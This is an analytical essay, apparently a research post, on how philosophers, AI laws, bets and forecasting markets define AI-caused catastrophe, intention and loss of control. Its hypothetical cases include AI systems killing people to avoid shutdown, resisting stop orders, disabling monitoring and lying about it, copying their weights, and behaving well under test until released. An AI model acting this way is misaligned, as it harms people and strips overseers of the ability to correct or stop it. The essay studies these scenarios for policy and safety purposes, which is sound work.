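Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined explorers trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. They have dynamite, and Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Jonathan Bennett later argued that even a pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government doesn't need them to be dead, only to seem dead until the war is over.

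The machines in Critch and Tsimerman's harvest story could make the explorers' excuse, since all they want is the material.

In 1989 Warren Quinn proposed a way around the problem. He asked whether the killer deliberately does something to the victims because doing it to them serves the killer's purpose, rather than whether the killer needs them to die. The explorers blow up the man to clear the exit, so it doesn't matter whether they would be glad if he survived. By the same reasoning, the harvest and case 2 belong with deliberate killing. Case 3 doesn't, because the AI's plan works without the AI doing anything to people.

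This seems the best way to keep deliberate killing a distinct category, and it gives Critch and Tsimerman a better reason to call the harvest intentional than any wish for people to die. Some cases remain unclear. If farmers refuse to leave their land and the AI removes them by force, it acts on them because they are in the way, so any deaths from the removal would be deliberate even if those from the later famine were not.

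Suppose the AI in case 2 also had a harmless sedative that took the same resources to use as the lethal disease. If it chose the disease because dead people never wake up, then death itself was useful to it, and separating the variables makes no difference.

### Blame without intention

The AI in case 3 can still be to blame for the deaths even if it didn't intend them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention, on a scale from 0 to 1. They start with how much more likely the chosen plan made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, then reduce that number if the alternative would have required a significant sacrifice.

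In case 3, expanding makes the deaths certain and waiting prevents them, so the difference in probability is 1. By waiting, the AI would lose 1 unit of value. If a judge sets the scale for such losses at 100, which treats a loss of 1 as trivial, the blame is 1 × (100 − 1)/100, or 0.99. This is almost the highest possible score, although the AI intended none of the deaths.

The measure is also useful for judging the AI that never checked whether its factories would cause a famine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sometimes judge an agent by the probability it should have assigned to an outcome instead of the one it did. Their example is a lazy doctor who thinks a drug is safe because he hasn't read the warnings that came with it. An AI that could have forecast the famine and didn't bother would score almost as high as one that knew. The AI in case 4 would score low if nobody could reasonably have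 foreseen what its chemical would do.

Case 6 resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of a fishing fleet. If each crew rightly expects the others to overfish, no single crew makes much difference, and each crew's blame is small. Yet the crews as a group could easily have saved the fish, so the group's blame is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among the crews.

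### The chairman who didn't care

Ordinary use of the word "intentionally" doesn't match the formal test. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, showed this with a short story. A company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment.

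Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In both versions, the chairman is equally indifferent to the environment, and any change to it is a side effect of making money. Yet 82% of those who read the harm version said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the help version said he helped it intentionally, according to figures that Knobe repeated in a later reply to critics.

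Joshua Knobe found much the same with a story closer to the test cases. A lieutenant sends soldiers to take a hill, knowing that the route will put them in the line of fire. He says he doesn't care what happens to them and only wants the hill. Some of them die, and most participants said that he had brought this about intentionally. When the route instead took the soldiers out of danger, most said that he had not brought that about intentionally.

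The AI in case 3 is as indifferent as the chairman. People may judge a machine differently from a human, but these results suggest that many would say the AI killed everyone intentionally. So when Joshua Achiam wrote about AGI that would "intentionally kill everyone", some readers may have taken that to include the famine, even if he meant to leave it out.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accepted that people talk this way but doubted that it shows what people mean by intention. People may say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. Whichever explanation is right, the chairman's state of mind is the same in both stories, so it can't explain why people's answers differ. Similarly, a poll finding that most people thought an AI had killed intentionally would be weak evidence about how the AI made its decision.

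### What investigators could observe

Ward and colleagues also offer a version of their test that needs no access to an agent's beliefs. Investigators change the situation so that an outcome is guaranteed, then watch whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, they take that as evidence that the agent was trying to produce the outcome.

They apply it to a program that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far end of each level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as usual. It had never been trying to get the coin, although it had collected one in every ordinary game. Another version, trained with coins in many different places, took the coin and stopped running to the end.

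Ward and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI language model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it started dropping hints about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said the word without prompting, but kept going when the user said "apple" instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys, so the test can detect intended means as well as intended ends.

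The goal in that experiment came entirely from the instructions. The AI in case 5 intends the deaths by the same test, because it would have no reason to spread the plague if everyone were already dying of it. It intends them as fully as the AI in case 1 does, although Shea might say that the purpose belongs to the murderer.

Researchers could put a factory AI in a simulation and tell it that a comet is about to kill everyone. If it then cancels its plan to release a disease, that would be evidence that it intended the deaths. They could also tell it that people have permanently lost the ability to shut it down, and see whether it still tries to kill them. But a capable AI may realise that it is in a simulation and behave well until it is out.

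The test can mislead even when the AI is honest. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added, in English, that they already knew how to make the explosive. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so a naive reading of the test implies that it had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues think it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned it, although they allow that it may have known and weighed helpfulness against harm differently the second time.

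This mistake could be serious in case 4. Suppose investigators tell the AI, in a simulation, that the world's crops will fail whatever it does. The AI would rather people lived, so it stops building chemical plants and starts looking for ways to grow food. On the same naive reading, this change would make the best-disposed AI of the test cases look as if it had intended the deaths. To avoid this, investigators need to know what the AI believed before they told it anything.

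Records can help with that. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research access to information about it. They spent six days working out how and why the agents had acted, and Platformer reports that their account ran to 91 pages. The agents had left a great deal of evidence, including written reasoning and messages to each other. Even so, Cheung notes that early reports got the agents' motive wrong.

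It is harder to find out what an AI foresaw than what it was aiming at. If the factory AI saved its forecasts, investigators could read in them that it expected a famine. If it didn't, they could show a copy of the AI a forecast of the famine and see whether it stopped building. This test would show whether the AI cares about a famine it knows about, but not whether it knew about this one when it covered the farmland.

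## How AI laws define catastrophe and loss of control

Legislators have written rules for advanced AI without agreement on what loss of control means or how to find out what an AI intends. Some definitions depend only on whether people can still direct the AI. Others borrow from criminal law, where a killer's state of mind usually matters. California and New York each combine both approaches in a single definition.

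### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which defines loss of control.

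The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes but doesn't require any of them. It also doesn't require that anyone die or, unlike the International AI Safety Report's definition, that control be hard to regain.

The word "reliably" helps case 2, in which the AI kills people because they can still shut it down, count as loss of control. An off switch that works only until the AI has a reason to disable it isn't reliable, so people had arguably lost control before the attack began. The same goes for case 3 if the AI would have resisted an order to stop building. The AI in case 4 would have obeyed such an order, so its mistake isn't a loss of control, except perhaps in the version where it opens 3,000 plants in a month and nobody can keep up. Case 6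 doesn't seem to fit the definition, because each AI's owner can still switch it off and the definition covers "a model", not a whole economy.

The Code may still cover case 4 as a different risk. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and another is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents". A new chemical that ruins the world's crops could well count as a chemical accident. The duty is weaker for case 6. Signatories must also consider a longer list of possible risks, such as concentration of power and threats to economic security, but they decide which of these their model poses.

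### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

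- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The clause on weapons fits case 5, where a murderer asks for a plague. The clause on crimes carries over the mental states that criminal law requires, but the clause on evasion mentions none. "Evading" suggests that the AI is doing something to get away, but the AI doesn't have to want or expect anyone's death.

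*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) notes that some researchers treat losing control of an AI as a harm in itself, while most treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. SB 53 also treats it as a dangerous state. Under this law, an AI that escapes its developer and does nothing else has not caused a catastrophe, but the developer has to consider the risk that it might go on to kill people.

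Case 2 satisfies both the crime clause and the evasion clause, since the AI kills deliberately to avoid being shut down. Case 3 is harder to classify.

### Whether the famine would be murder

Whether the crime clause applies to case 3 depends on whether a human who knowingly caused the same famine, without wanting anyone dead, would be guilty of murder.

Murder in California requires malice, but courts can find implied malice even when the killer didn't intend to kill. The Supreme Court of California reaffirmed the test for implied malice in *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which a woman's dogs had killed a neighbour. The killer must have deliberately done something whose natural consequences are dangerous to life, known that it endangered someone's life, and acted with "conscious disregard for life". Knowing only that someone might be seriously injured isn't enough.

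A human factory owner who did what the AI did would probably meet this test. The owner built the factories deliberately, and starvation is the natural consequence of destroying the world's farmland. Refusing even a short delay after reading the forecasts is strong evidence of disregard for life.

Unlike the English rule, California's doesn't require the deaths to be virtually certain. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Taylor* gives the example of a drunk driver whom prosecutors could charge with murder for killing a mother and her six-year-old daughter, though most drunk drivers don't kill anyone. So a factory owner who thought a famine was only 60% likely, and whom an English lawyer would call reckless, could be guilty of murder in California. The number of victims doesn't matter either. The court held that disregard for "life in general" is enough and that the killer needn't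 know that each victim exists.

The answer can still be disputed, because the killing must be unlawful and buying land to build factories is normally legal. Somebody who turns one farm into a warehouse isn't guilty of murder if the price of bread rises and a poor person goes hungry, partly because other farmers can grow more wheat. That defence gets weaker as the farmland runs out, and would hardly help someone who took the last of it. A jury might also have trouble deciding when the construction became criminal.

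Whether the AI acts or fails to act also matters. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 520* (2025), requires either an act that caused death or a failure to perform a legal duty. Suppose the AI leaves the farmland alone but stops running the trucks that bring food to the cities. A human who did this would be guilty only if the law required them to keep the trucks running. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the imagined human has the legal duties of a trucking company or of a bystander.

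The imagined human's state of mind causes a similar problem. The crime clause refers to "conduct", but the same conduct can be murder or an innocent mistake, depending on what the person knew. The most sensible reading is that the human knows what the AI knew and cares as little as it did. Investigators would then have to find out what the AI foresaw, which is difficult. With human defendants, juries infer this from the evidence. In one case summarised by SCOCAL, an archive of the court's decisions, the jury could infer that a man knew his fatal attack was dangerous from how he carried it out and from his jokes about it afterwards. An AI's saved forecasts would be better evidence, but its developer could still argue that a machine doesn't know or disregard anything.

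The crime clause might not apply even if everyone agreed that the famine was murder. If managers had reviewed and approved every factory, the AI would have acted with meaningful human oversight, and the managers might be the ones guilty of murder. A lawyer could also argue that a famine lasting several years isn't "a single incident", in which case no part of the definition would apply.

The evasion clause makes most of these questions unnecessary. If people ordered the AI in case 3 to stop and it got around their controls to keep building, it was evading control, and nobody has to imagine a human in its place or decide what it intended.

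Some cases fall under neither clause. The factory AI that never checked whether its projects would cause a famine didn't know about the danger, so a human in its position would lack implied malice and be guilty of manslaughter at most, which isn't among the listed crimes. If nobody told it to stop, it didn't evade anyone's control either. The honest mistake in case 4 also falls under neither clause, and a danger that nobody could have foreseen isn't a "foreseeable" risk. Case 6 is outside the definition because it happens over many years, no single model causes it, and buying land at the market price is neither a crime nor an evasion of control.

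### New York

New York passed a law with a wider crime clause and soon replaced it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage. Apart from harm involving weapons, harm counted only if an AI caused it by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human did it.

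Those words are not in the replacement act, which copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026). The law firm Cooley notes the same change in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the replacement on March 27, 2026, and that the replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", though her complaint was about the whole bill, not this phrase in particular.

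In New York, a person who fails to notice an obvious and deadly risk can be guilty of criminally negligent homicide, which is probably the kind of crime the law's original wording was meant to cover. If the factory AI that never checked caused a famine through gross carelessness, the famine would therefore have been a critical harm under that wording. Under the new wording, it is a catastrophe only if the AI also evaded control.

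New York's new definition also covers cases like one where an AI ignores an order to shut down a power station, and a fault that nobody could have predicted then kills 200 people. The original definition would probably have missed this because ignoring an engineer's order isn't usually a crime, although the original law did require developers to test whether their models could evade control. Case 3 probably counts under either definition, because a human who knowingly starved everyone would be at least reckless, and New York's murder law includes killing with "depraved indifference to human life".

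The change of definition matters less than it would have a year earlier, because the definition now has weaker legal consequences. The original version banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The replacement drops the ban, relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

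### A federal bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much broader definition in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill they introduced on the day SB 53 became law. Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI disobeys its instructions or programming, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, acts beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, undermines oversight or shutdown, or behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

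Only this last item mentions harm. If a chatbot replies in French after its operator told it to use English, that counts as a loss-of-control scenario because the chatbot broke a rule. The bill also includes unintended goals, so every misaligned AI counts as a loss of control, and cases 2, 3 and 4 qualify before anyone has died. Case 6 doesn't clearly qualify, since each AI is doing the job it was given. The bill's wider term, "adverse AI incident", might include part of case 6, because it covers a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

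Stix and colleagues worry that without a workable definition, people will "cry wolf" about events that fall short of a real loss of control. This bill's broad definition would make that likely, though the breadth would do less damage than in a criminal law because the bill's main purpose is testing. Developers of the largest models would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme that would collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents, and those that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. But nearly every model eventually breaks some rule, so a test that counted all seven kinds equally would find a probability close to 100% for every model and wouldn't distinguish dangerous models from clumsy ones.

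Congress hasn't passed the bill, which was still in committee in mid-2026 according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

| | Case 2: removes a threat | Case 3: foresees a famine and goes ahead | Case 4: unforeseen mistake | Case 6: many AIs crowd people out |
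|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes | Yes, if it would have resisted | Not as loss of control, but perhaps as a chemical accident | Not as loss of control |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Yes, under both clauses | Probably as murder, and as evasion if it got around an order to stop | No, unless it also evaded control | No |
| RAISE Act, original version | Yes | Yes, as at least a reckless crime | No, unless the mistake was grossly negligent | No |
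| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes, because nobody intended its goals | Not clearly |

### What developers must look for and report

These definitions matter before an extinction, since no court would exist afterward to apply them. They determine which dangers a company has to look for and which smaller incidents it has to report.

California's and New York's laws require large developers to publish how they test for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how they reduce that risk. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company therefore has to consider whether its AI might kill people to avoid being shut down. Neither law clearly requires it to consider whether an obedient AI might mistakenly design a chemical that ruins crops. Signatories of the EU Code probably do have to consider that, though they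 wouldn't call such an accident a loss of control.

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is a danger of imminent death or serious injury. Under both laws, these incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so a single victim is enough, but neither law defines "loss of control". They also include an AI deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

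Suppose a company's AI misjudges a reaction while running a chemical plant, and the resulting leak kills one worker. The AI shuts the plant down as soon as someone tells it to. If loss of control means being unable to stop the AI, the company doesn't have to report this in California or New York. Under the European Commission's Code, the company has ten days to report any death that its model led to, directly or indirectly.

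In the second case, the AI ignores an order to stop for three hours and then complies. It doesn't deceive anyone, and nobody is hurt. California and New York don't require a report. The EU Code calls an event that could have become a serious incident a "near miss". Signatories have to consider near misses when they identify risks, but they don't have to report a near miss by itself. New York's original law might have required a report within 72 hours, because its reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of increased risk.

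In the third case, the AI disables part of its monitoring and lies about it. California and New York would require a report if this behavior showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. If the AI had also copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage, the EU Code would require a report within five days.

The refusal to stop is the incident most like cases 2 and 3, and the only one that all the current rules could miss. When an AI with little power refuses to stop for three hours, people can investigate why it resisted while they can still correct it. Regulators can learn more about case 4 from the leak, but the California and New York laws largely leave that case out.

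A company may not know within 72 hours whether its AI made a mistake, ignored a danger or meant to kill someone. The EU Code therefore lets the company first report the harm and the events that led to it, and analyze the root cause later. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

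## How bets and prediction markets settle what counts

People who bet on the end of the world can define it however they like, as long as they agree on the definition first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the fear of AI fanciful, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

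Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front because Yudkowsky couldn't collect anything after the end of the world.

### When the world has ended

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which describe one situation that definitely counts. No biological humans are left on the surface of the Earth, and an AGI outside human control is using most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" for things of little humane value. The endowment is everything that people could ever have reached and used, including other galaxies. This situation counts whatever the AI wanted.

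Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would win even if a war killed all but a thousand people. He would also win if AIs let people keep the solar system and took the other galaxies, although Bostrom's definition counts that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

The condition about resources is there because Yudkowsky cares most about what happens to them. The condition also helps Caplan in one unusual case. If everyone chose to copy their mind into a computer and give up their body, no biological humans would be left. But the world wouldn't have ended in Yudkowsky's sense if those people used the galaxies for things they valued.

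A human's motive does matter in one part of the bet. Caplan wins if somebody who controlled an AGI "specifically wanted to end it in a specific way" and succeeded, but not if somebody simply built an AGI and released it. If a person released an AGI hoping it would kill everyone, Yudkowsky would probably win, because hoping for a result isn't the same as controlling the AGI.

Yudkowsky therefore wins in cases 2 and 3, unless factories that serve nobody have some humane value. Caplan wins in case 5, where the AI obeys a murderer, and in case 7, where nobody dies. Case 1 is less clear, because an AI that only wanted a world without people might do nothing more once they were dead, and so divert no resources. Yudkowsky would probably still win, since the terms allow for other ways the world could end and an empty universe also has little humane value.

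Cases 4 and 6 depend on what "under human control" means. In case 4 the AI would have closed its plants if anyone had asked, but nobody could direct it once everyone was dead. In case 6 each owner could switch off one AI, but nobody could stop the whole process. The terms leave ambiguous cases to a third party both men accept, who must decide mainly by what is happening to the resources. That test favours Yudkowsky if the machines are still carrying on with their work.

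The rule for ambiguous cases could also favour Caplan. Suppose that after its fatal mistake, the AI in case 4 fills the galaxy with new civilizations that are rich in art and friendship. Everyone on Earth is dead and the AI is outside human control, but Caplan would win his bet that AI wouldn't end the world, because the resources are going to something of value. He would also win if the AI had killed everyone deliberately, as in case 2, and then built something equally good.

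The terms also don't cover accidents with an obedient AI, such as Joshua Achiam's superweapon example. The AGI that helped people build the weapon was under human control, so the example doesn't fit the situation Yudkowsky described. Nobody wanted to end the world, so the rule about deliberate destruction doesn't apply either. The third party would have to decide, but couldn't because they would be dead.

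### Why the cause hardly affects the money

Caplan wrote that he would gladly have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect if the world ended, whatever the cause. The clause about human control could change who gets the $200 only if no biological humans were left on the Earth's surface but both men, or their heirs, still existed somewhere, perhaps on Mars or as copies in a computer. In every other future, either people are alive on Earth and Caplan wins, or nobody is left to pay him.

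A larger bet sets no condition on the cause of death. Vasco Grilo, who donates to animal charities, made the bet in June 2024 with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice.

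The repayment terms don't mention AI, although the title does. If an asteroid killed everyone, Colbourn would owe nothing. If an AI killed everyone except one of his heirs, that heir would owe the full amount. Colbourn therefore keeps the money if any of cases 1 to 6 happens in time, and pays in case 7. The bet is still open, with payment due in January 2028.

Colbourn has since also accepted Caplan's terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan calls the clause about biological humans the central term of the original bet and doesn't mention the clause about human control.

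### The odds depend on the interest rate

We can work out how likely doom must be for such a bet to be fair by comparing it with an ordinary investment. At a real (after-inflation) rate of return *r*, $100 grows to 100 × (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars in *T* years. The optimist who lends the $100 gets $200 if people survive and nothing if they don't, an average of 200 × *s* dollars, where *s* is the chance of survival. The two amounts are equal when *s* = (1 + *r*)^*T* / 2.

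The first bet lasts 13 years. If people survive, Caplan doubles his money, a real return of about 5.5% a year. If he invested his $100 at a real rate of 2% instead, it would grow to about $129. The bet therefore breaks even at a survival chance of 129/200, or about 65%. It favours Caplan if the chance of doom is below about 35%, and Yudkowsky if it is higher.

Grilo did a similar calculation with a rate of 5%, the average real return on global stocks from 1900 to 2022. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by January 2028. He is due €20,000, so he breaks even if the chance of getting it is 60%.

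That 60% has to cover both the risk that everyone dies and the risk that Colbourn doesn't pay. Grilo put the chance of extinction at about one in ten million per year, but he expected to receive only about 90% of the bet's potential benefits. For him, almost all the risk is that Colbourn will be unable or unwilling to pay.

| Bet | Real return if people survive | Break-even chance of doom if money earns 2% | Break-even chance of doom if money earns 5% |
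|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 to 2030 | 5.5% a year | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 to 2028 | 21% a year | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 to 2030 | At least 19% a year | About 46% | About 40% |

The percentages for doom assume that the pessimist always pays if people survive, and spends the money while it is still of use.

Which side of the longest bet to take can depend on the interest rate. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of doom by 2030 should take Caplan's side if money earns 2% and Yudkowsky's side if it earns 5%. Caplan called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

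Yudkowsky said in a comment that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the probability of doom, so it also doesn't show that he put the chance above 35%. He explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world surviving in order to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability and my amazing bet-losing ability".

The shorter bets are worth taking only for people who are more pessimistic. Caplan argues that believers in doom should find his new bet more attractive than the old one, because AI has developed faster since 2017 than most people expected. But Colbourn, like Yudkowsky, has to repay twice what he received, and he has to do it after less than four years instead of 13. At a 2% rate, he needs to think doom is about 46% likely for the bet to pay, compared with 35% for Yudkowsky.

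### Loans by another name

The economist Scott Sumner objected that Caplan's first bet was just a loan. "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" he asked in a comment. But he was happy with it as a way for two well-known people to put their predictions on record.

The objection is right about the finances, because anyone who takes out a 30-year loan and dies with everyone else in the fourth year will never repay most of it. An ordinary loan therefore already includes a bet on extinction, and a pessimist needs a special bet only if it is cheaper than borrowing from a bank.

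Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a loan would have been cheaper for Colbourn than his bet with Grilo. Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about 15,000 four years later, whereas under the bet he owes 20,000 plus inflation. Other readers also wrote that no beliefs could make the bet rational for him.

Colbourn said he had no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year, at a rate that could rise. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than double the amount in 2028, because it might help prevent doom. But his main reason for betting was to show publicly that he meant what he said about AI, which a bank loan wouldn't have done.

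That may be a good reason to bet, but it makes the odds even less informative, because someone who accepts a poor rate to get publicity is partly paying for the publicity. Colbourn said he would have preferred to bet against someone who completely dismissed the danger of AI, because that would have sent a stronger signal.

Caplan uses the comparison with loans against the pessimists, writing that he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is too quick, because someone who thinks there is a 35% chance of doom by 2030 also thinks that, if they borrowed, there is a 65% chance they would be alive and deep in debt. Colbourn did in effect borrow €10,000, but the money went to a campaign to prevent the disaster rather than to personal enjoyment.

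The lender also has to trust the borrower. Grilo has to rely on Colbourn's promise unless Colbourn locks away the €20,000 he might owe, which would leave him with less money to use than if he had never made the bet. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 in total, but had trouble finding a way to guarantee payment to strangers. He had heard that a contract using his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable.

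People can avoid most of these difficulties by betting on outcomes that would leave both bettors alive. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on the size of the world economy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Neither pays in advance, so the interest rate doesn't affect the odds, and Karnofsky breaks even on average if he has a one-in-six chance of winning.

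The cause doesn't matter here either. Karnofsky would win if a nuclear war halved the world's output, or if misaligned AIs quadrupled it for their own purposes. In Case 7, Caplan would beat Yudkowsky because people were still alive, but he would lose to Karnofsky if the AIs running the world's industries produced enough.

### Disasters with survivors

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share can be used to estimate the event's probability. A share in human extinction is useless to its owner even if extinction happens, so traders have no financial reason to hold one until the end, however worried they are. After a smaller disaster, people are still alive to collect, and somebody has to decide whether AI caused it.

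Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that any user can write. One question is *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* The deaths count only if the AI did something its operators didn't expect and couldn't reasonably have predicted. They don't count if the operators knew about the risk and ignored it, or if humans made the decisions and used the AI only as a tool.

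In a smaller version of case 3, a factory AI takes over one region's farmland and a million people starve. Under the question, the deaths count if only the AI had seen the famine forecast, but not if its operators had also read it and done nothing. The AI's attitude is the same either way, so the result depends on what humans knew.

Read literally, the exclusion could rule out case 2. Researchers have warned for many years that an AI might kill people to avoid being shut down. If a company knew about these warnings and released such an AI anyway, the deaths wouldn't count. Strangely, such an AI would become less likely to count as rogue as the danger became better known. The question's author probably had more specific risks in mind, such as a known fault in one system, but the criteria don't include that limit.

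Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* instead requires that the AI be the main cause and that it did something most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. Killing people because they are a threat is malicious, and knowingly starving them is at least reckless, so the deaths would count whether they were a means or a side effect.

These two tests give opposite answers for a smaller version of case 4. Suppose a chemical from the AI's plant ruins several countries' crops and ten million people die, although the best chemists in the world would have approved it. Nobody could have predicted these deaths, so the question about rogue AI includes them. But this also means the AI's judgement wasn't poor, so the question about an AI disaster leaves them out.

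Some authors rely on blame instead. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a market on how much harm an AI system will do in a three-day period, requires the AI to be the primary cause, which the criteria compare to being legally or morally at fault. The time limit may exclude more cases than the fault requirement does, because a famine takes months and even a very deadly engineered disease would probably take more than three days to kill most of its victims.

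Another question on Manifold depends on whether people blame AI for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035. The author later explained that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars could add up over time, even if the cars were safer than human drivers, so the answer could be yes because of a technology that had saved lives overall.

The questions also differ on who is to blame when a person uses an AI to kill. The question about rogue AI excludes case 5 because it was a human decision. Under Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, the organisation that built the AI is responsible, not the murderer who used it, unless the AI played only a trivial role. If many AIs cause extinction together, every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor is responsible. In case 6 that might be none of them, since a competitor's AI would replace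 any single company's AI that was removed.

Metaculus, a forecasting website where people submit probabilities instead of trading, uses a simpler definition. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The event is an AI catastrophe if it results principally from the deployment of AI systems. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, 468 forecasters gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode".

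This definition includes large versions of cases 2, 3 and 4, and applying it doesn't require finding out what the AI intended or foresaw. Case 5 is harder to classify because the plague might result principally from the AI, which designed and spread it, or from the murderer, who asked for it. The phrase "failure-mode" also suggests that something went wrong with the AI, but the AI in case 5 did exactly what its user wanted.

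For extinction, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) asked experts and skilled forecasters about the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as "a proximate cause". The word "a" allows for several causes, so case 5 counts too, since the murderer and the AI could both be proximate causes of the plague.

Under the 5,000 threshold, extinction can also be counted while some people are still alive. A war that left a thousand survivors would count here as AI-caused extinction if AI was a proximate cause, but Caplan would win his bet with Yudkowsky.

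lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, put a version of this question on Metaculus. Its fine print requires that the event would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the year before it. This could exclude a slow death. If people in case 4 switched off the AI when the crops failed and then lived on stored food for 18 months, the population might not fall below 5,000 until more than a year after the AI had stopped.

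In October 2025 the forecast from 76 Metaculus forecasters was 2%. Metaculus scores people for being right rather than paying them, but nobody will receive a score after extinction. A forecaster who cared only about that score would do best to answer close to 0%, so the figure may be too low even as a summary of what those 76 people believe.

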